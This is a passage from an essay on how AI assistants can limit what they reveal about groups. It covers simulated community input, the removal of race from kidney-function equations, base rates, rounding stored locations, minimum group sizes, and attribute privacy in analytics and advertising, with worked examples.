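Wang and colleagues accept that simulation may be justified when it supplements real participants, or when involving people would be too expensive or would distress them. An assistant writing a weekly plan has a similar justification, since it cannot consult the congregation without exposing the user's conversation. If it does not imagine anyone else's perspective, it considers only the user's interests.

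How accurate a simulation has to be depends on its use. An assistant that imagines a worshipper's objection might leave out an address or ask the user a question, and if the worshipper would not have objected, the user has lost a few seconds. If it imagines that the members agree and shares the address, a mistake could lead to a deportation. The assistant can therefore treat a simulated objection as a reason for care, but it should never treat simulated agreement as consent.

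The assistant also does not need to imitate an ethnic or religious identity. Wang and colleagues compared ways of getting a wide range of answers from models, including answers to a question about the possible harms of a new app. Every model could produce its widest range without demographic identities, and randomly assigned life stories usually worked best. For case B, an assistant could imagine someone whose visa has expired, someone hiding from a violent former partner and a minister who wants more visitors. Their disagreements would be more informative than a single speech by "a migrant".

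A community could improve the simulation by supplying the model behind it. *Positive Alignment* describes a system called Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to small models that represent particular communities or perspectives. Developers can add new small models without retraining the general one. The simulation would have some of a tribe's authority if the tribe built and approved its own small model and could replace it when it was wrong, but none if a developer built the model from what outsiders had written about the tribe.

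Simulation could also give developers an excuse to stop asking real people. Wang and colleagues quote a warning that when prediction takes few resources, letting people decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly". A developer should therefore use simulation before release to find questions to ask a community, then compare the community's answers with the model's.

A community should not decide alone how much its interest counts, even if it describes that interest perfectly. Its members know best what they fear, but they are also a party to the conflict, and any group could claim that its fears outweigh a user's convenience. The general public is better placed to decide, provided it hears from the group first. Participants in the 2023 vote could have judged whether an employer's slightly fuller calendar was worth the risk of a deportation, but nobody asked them to.

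## What can an assistant do besides answer or refuse?

An assistant can help a user while revealing less about people outside the conversation, for example by leaving an address out of an employer's copy. It can also change how it reaches an answer and what it remembers afterwards, and its developer can limit what the company learns from all users' conversations combined.

### Measuring the person instead of guessing from the group

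If an assistant can measure something about a user directly, it has less reason to estimate it from the user's ethnicity. American medicine made a similar change in 2021, when it began removing race from the equation that estimates kidney function.

Kidney function is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. To measure it directly, doctors infuse a chemical and track how quickly it leaves the body. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter slowly. In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured function. The equation introduced in 2009 therefore raised a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. An estimate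 of 55 became about 64, which could hide kidney disease, since a rate below 60 is one of the signs doctors use to diagnose it. Such adjustments also made some Black patients wait longer for a transplant, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. (OPTN is the network that manages organ transplants in the United States.)

The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced that a task force had recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function that doesn't use race. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the alternatives in 4,050 people with directly measured kidney function, 579 of whom were Black.

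| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Creatinine, with race (2009)** | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| **The same, with the race term deleted** | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| **Creatinine, refitted without race (2021)** | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| **Creatinine and cystatin C, with race** | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

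Removing race without adding a new measurement more than doubled the gap. Inker and colleagues also varied the share of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation, from none to all. This changed each group's error but not the gap between them. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that an estimate of 75 now corresponds to very different measured kidney function in Black and non-Black patients. This objection is sound for the creatinine equation.

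Adding a measurement of cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, helps more. The standard equation based on cystatin C alone has never included race. When Inker and colleagues combined it with creatinine and left race out, the gap was smaller than with the new creatinine equation, and more than 90% of estimates in both groups came within 30% of the measured value. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of English adults with moderate kidney disease, found race-free creatinine equations less accurate for Black than for white participants, but no such difference with cystatin C. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* put the average error of equations using both substances at 1.8 in each group, but the figure for Black participants could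 plausibly range from 6.1 in one direction to 2.6 in the other.

The new creatinine equation has changed who gets a diagnosis. *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications* estimated that it raises the share of Black adults with a result below 60 from 7.1% to 9.9% and lowers the share among other adults from 7.5% to 5.9%. More than five million Americans move to a different stage. Deleting the race term without refitting the equation, as some hospitals had done, would have had a larger effect. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that this would raise the share among Black adults from 5.8% to 10.4%, an increase of nearly a million people. Some of them would get treatment earlier, while others would get an unnecessary diagnosis or lose access to drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

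For transplants, the new equation made little difference until hospitals corrected past decisions. In the six months after OPTN banned race-based estimates in July 2022, it saw no large change in the number of Black candidates joining the waiting list or receiving a kidney. From January 2023, Black candidates could regain the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. According to the American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*, a study linked the policy to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. But the correction depended on old laboratory results, and *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104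 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital lacked the necessary records.

An assistant interpreting a creatinine result should use the race-free equation and suggest a cystatin C test if the result is close to a threshold. This means another blood test for the user, and not every laboratory can do it quickly or cheaply.

In case A, the user's DNA file can replace most of what ancestry would have told the assistant. Suppose a test detects 99% of founder variants and never reports one that isn't there. A negative result lowers an Ashkenazi user's chance of carrying one from 1 in 40 to

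(0.025 × 0.01) / (0.025 × 0.01 + 0.975) ≈ 0.00026,

or about 1 in 3,900. For someone who has not taken a test, ancestry is still a good reason to take one.

Better measurement does not always protect the group, though. If an assistant advised an underwriter to replace surnames with genetic tests, most Ashkenazi applicants would get a fairer price, but carriers would pay for their full genetic risk. To protect carriers as well, the assistant would have to leave genetic risk out of the assessment.

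### Saying how sure the answer is and whom it concerns

Where no measurement exists, an assistant may have to rely on a base rate, and it should say how well that rate fits the user. A grandparent who carries a founder variant has a one in four chance of passing it down to a given grandchild. Someone whose only Ashkenazi ancestor is one grandparent therefore has a chance of about

1/40 × 1/4 = 1/160

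of carrying a variant inherited from that grandparent. An assistant that saw an Ashkenazi surname and answered "1 in 40" could overstate the risk fourfold.

An assistant can also give a range, because an estimate that is right on average may be wrong for the person asking. Kidney specialists consider an estimate acceptable if it is within 30% of the measured value, so an acceptable estimate of 60 could mean a true rate anywhere from about 46 (60/1.3) to 86 (60/0.7). With the creatinine equations, 10–15% of people had even larger errors. A range is a less simple answer, though, and it protects nobody if the user then repeats only the estimate.

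An assistant should also tell the user when an answer concerns other people. If the DNA file in case A contains a founder variant, the assistant can explain that the user's siblings may carry it too. The user then has to decide whether to tell them, which they may not have wanted to do, and the warning helps a sister only if the user passes it on. She may also prefer not to know, so the assistant should leave that conversation to the user rather than offer to email her. Users would soon stop reading such warnings if they came with every answer, so the assistant should keep them for serious and specific consequences.

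### Limits on memory, places and times

Users distinguish between an assistant drawing an inference, keeping it and passing it on. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their conversations. On a five-point scale, participants' average comfort was 3.75 with the AI platform using an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it and 2.34 with outside services acting on it. They rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

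The study was small, and participants judged only inferences about themselves. A user who is happy for an assistant to remember a Friday appointment may not have thought about the other 49 members of the congregation. Still, the results support using an inference for the current task and then discarding it.

Deleting the inference achieves little if the assistant keeps the data behind it. An assistant that deletes the congregation's meeting place but keeps the coordinates can work out the meeting place again. It could instead delete both and store only that the user is busy on Fridays from seven to nine, which is enough for most future plans. The user would then have to upload the data again for anything that depends on location. Deletion also wouldn't remove copies held by the phone company or a data broker.

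If the assistant must store locations, it can store them less precisely. Rounding coordinates to two decimal places instead of five leaves a location uncertain by about a kilometre rather than a metre. That hides a building well in a city, but in the countryside there may be only one place of worship within a kilometre, so the rounded location can still identify it.

Moving each recorded visit by a random distance is a worse method, because the errors average out. If the assistant shifts each of 26 Friday visits independently, with a typical error of 500 metres in each direction, the average of the 26 points has a typical error of only

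500 / √26 ≈ 98 metres.

Rounding to a fixed grid avoids this, because repeated visits to the same place all give the same rounded point. Times need rounding too, since anyone who knows the neighbourhood and the exact hour can look for a building where a service starts then. But an assistant with only rounded times can't tell the user when to leave home, so it should use exact places and times while planning and round only what it stores or sends.

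When a message would carry sensitive details to someone outside the setting they came from, the assistant should first show the user exactly what the recipient will see, with those details left out unless the user adds them. Each check takes a few seconds and partly defeats the purpose of an assistant that works unattended. The assistant should not ask in other cases, because people who face many such requests tend to approve them without reading.

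### Limits on what the company learns

The company that runs the assistant can also learn about groups by pooling many users' conversations. A common safeguard is a minimum group size, which forbids reports on fewer than, say, 100 people. This stops the company from reporting directly on a congregation of 50, but two permitted reports can together reveal the same information. Suppose one report covers all 1,000 users in a neighbourhood, 120 of whom have asked about immigration law. Another covers the 950 who do not visit the congregation's address on Fridays, 100 of whom have asked. Subtracting the second from the first shows that 20 of the 50 people who do visit have asked about immigration law.

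A minimum group size does not protect Ashkenazi Jews either, because they are numerous enough to pass any threshold. It can also harm small groups that want to be studied. A strict minimum might have hidden the heart disorder that researchers found among the Gitxsan.

Differential privacy leaves a group's pattern visible. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2021) aims to hide that pattern. In a table with a row for each person and a column for each attribute, differential privacy protects each row, whereas attribute privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about a whole column.

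The data holder first names a secret, such as the share of users who carry a founder variant, and the possible values that outsiders should not be able to tell apart, such as 2% and 5%. It also has to describe how the secret might be related to the other columns. A procedure M then protects the secret if, for any two of those values a and b and any set of possible results T,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T | a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) ∈ T | b] + δ,

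where X is the data, ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a small allowance for failure. Whatever the company publishes must have been almost as likely if the secret had been different. The secret can concern only the people in the data, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, or the wider population they come from.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate one mechanism with a school that wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their families' average income. Suppose, using invented figures, that the school has 100 students, with standard deviations of 10 kg for weight and $20,000 for income, and a correlation of 0.2 between the two. Nobody should be able to tell an average income of $50,000 from one of $60,000, with the privacy parameters set at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001.

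1. The school works out how far the secret could shift the published figure. Each $1,000 of average income goes with 0.1 kg of average weight (0.2 × 10 / 20), so a difference of $10,000 shifts it by 1 kg.
2. It calculates how much random variation would hide that shift. The formula is √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) times the shift, divided by ε, which gives about 9.7 kg.
3. It subtracts the variation already present. Even if average income were fixed, the average weight of 100 students would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1 kg. Since variances add, the school needs noise with a variance of about 9.7² − 1² ≈ 93, or a standard deviation of 9.6 kg.
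4. It adds random noise of that size to the true average and publishes the result.

An average weight with a typical error of nearly 10 kg is almost useless. If the correlation were only 0.02, step 2 would require less than 1 kg of variation. Chance alone would supply that much, so the school could publish the exact average.

Adding people to the data helps under differential privacy but not here. The shift comes from everyone's income together, so it stays at 1 kg regardless of the school's size.

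The loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because any statistic that would help someone estimate the secret has to become unreliable for everybody. A company that hid how many of its Ashkenazi users carry a founder variant would also have to blur those users' cancer rates, since the two are related. Both insurers and doctors would then learn less from the data.

The company also has to choose the right secret and correctly describe how it relates to the other data. If the true correlation is stronger than the company allowed for, the guarantee fails. Allowing for every possible relationship is safe but requires more noise. In an example with four people, Zhang and colleagues needed four times as much when they assumed nothing about the relationship as when they assumed a weak one. Deleting the sensitive column is no substitute for adding noise, because other columns can reveal much of the same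 information.

### Hiding what advertisers learn

In *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) propose applying attribute privacy to the reports advertisers receive about their audiences. Assistants now face the same problem because, as Monteiro and colleagues note, OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with ChatGPT.

An advertiser can show two versions of an advertisement to similar people and compare the responses. If an advertisement for meal kits does better with a toddler in the picture, many of the people who saw it are probably parents. The advertiser can also limit the audience to people on a mailing list. Hogan and colleagues imagine a report of an unusually high rate of cancer in a science-fiction book club. This would be a fact about particular people the advertiser can already identify, unlike the discovery that smoking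 causes cancer. Someone with the congregation's mailing list could test an advertisement for immigration lawyers to learn how many members fear deportation.

Hogan and colleagues proved that any useful advertising system that protects its reports with differential privacy must still violate attribute privacy for at least one attribute. If the reports didn't depend on what the audience was like, advertisers would learn nothing from them. Under differential privacy, an advertiser can still learn the same thing but needs a larger campaign to do it.

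Hogan and colleagues therefore suggest protecting sensitive attributes, such as health and sexuality, while letting advertisers learn about harmless ones. The software that produces the reports would then need data on whom each advertisement targeted, which current proposals deliberately withhold from it. So protecting the group could require combining more data about its members. The researchers also expect considerable technical and legal obstacles.

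### Case A: keeping the benefit

In case A, the user loses little from most of these measures. The assistant can check the DNA file for the founder variants and, if it finds one, advise the user to have a clinical laboratory confirm it before deciding about surgery. If it finds none, it should say which variants the file might have missed, because a family history of cancer could have another cause. It can then delete the file and keep only what the user asks it to remember, such as the date of the next scan.

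The company can also exclude the file from advertising audiences and model training without making the answer worse, because the user came for medical advice. Medical research is a harder case, since the user is benefiting from results that earlier carriers shared. After answering, the company could ask whether the user would like to contribute to a study with its own ethical oversight, and the user could decline without penalty.

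A user who learns they carry a variant still learns something about their sister's risk. The assistant could prevent that only by withholding the result from the user too.

### Case B: when the plan is the exposure

The sensitive facts in case B are a place and a time, which a weekly plan normally includes. The assistant can use the exact coordinates to allow for travel time but write only "busy, 7 to 9" on Friday, since the user knows where they will be. But if the user wants directions or a reminder to leave, the address may have to go into a calendar that other people can see.

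The employer's copy can leave out the address, but the employer asked which evenings are free, and a full list would show that the user is never free on Fridays. If most Sunday mornings are missing too, the employer might guess the user's religion. The assistant could list only two or three free evenings, though the user might lose a shift as a result. The user knows the employer, so the assistant should explain the choice and let the user make it. Without the address, the remaining risk falls mainly on the user, because the employer would not learn where the congregation meets from guessing the user's religion.

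The company should keep the address out of its maps and advertising audiences no matter how many users visit it, because a minimum group size would stop protecting the congregation once enough of its members used the assistant.

Sometimes the assistant can't fulfill a request without disclosing information. For example, a member of a congregation might ask it to tell a newly arrived family when and where the next service is, and a vaguer message would be no use to them. The assistant can suggest a private message instead of a public post and check that it has the right recipient, but then it must either send the address or refuse. It should usually send it, because members normally expect one another to invite newcomers.
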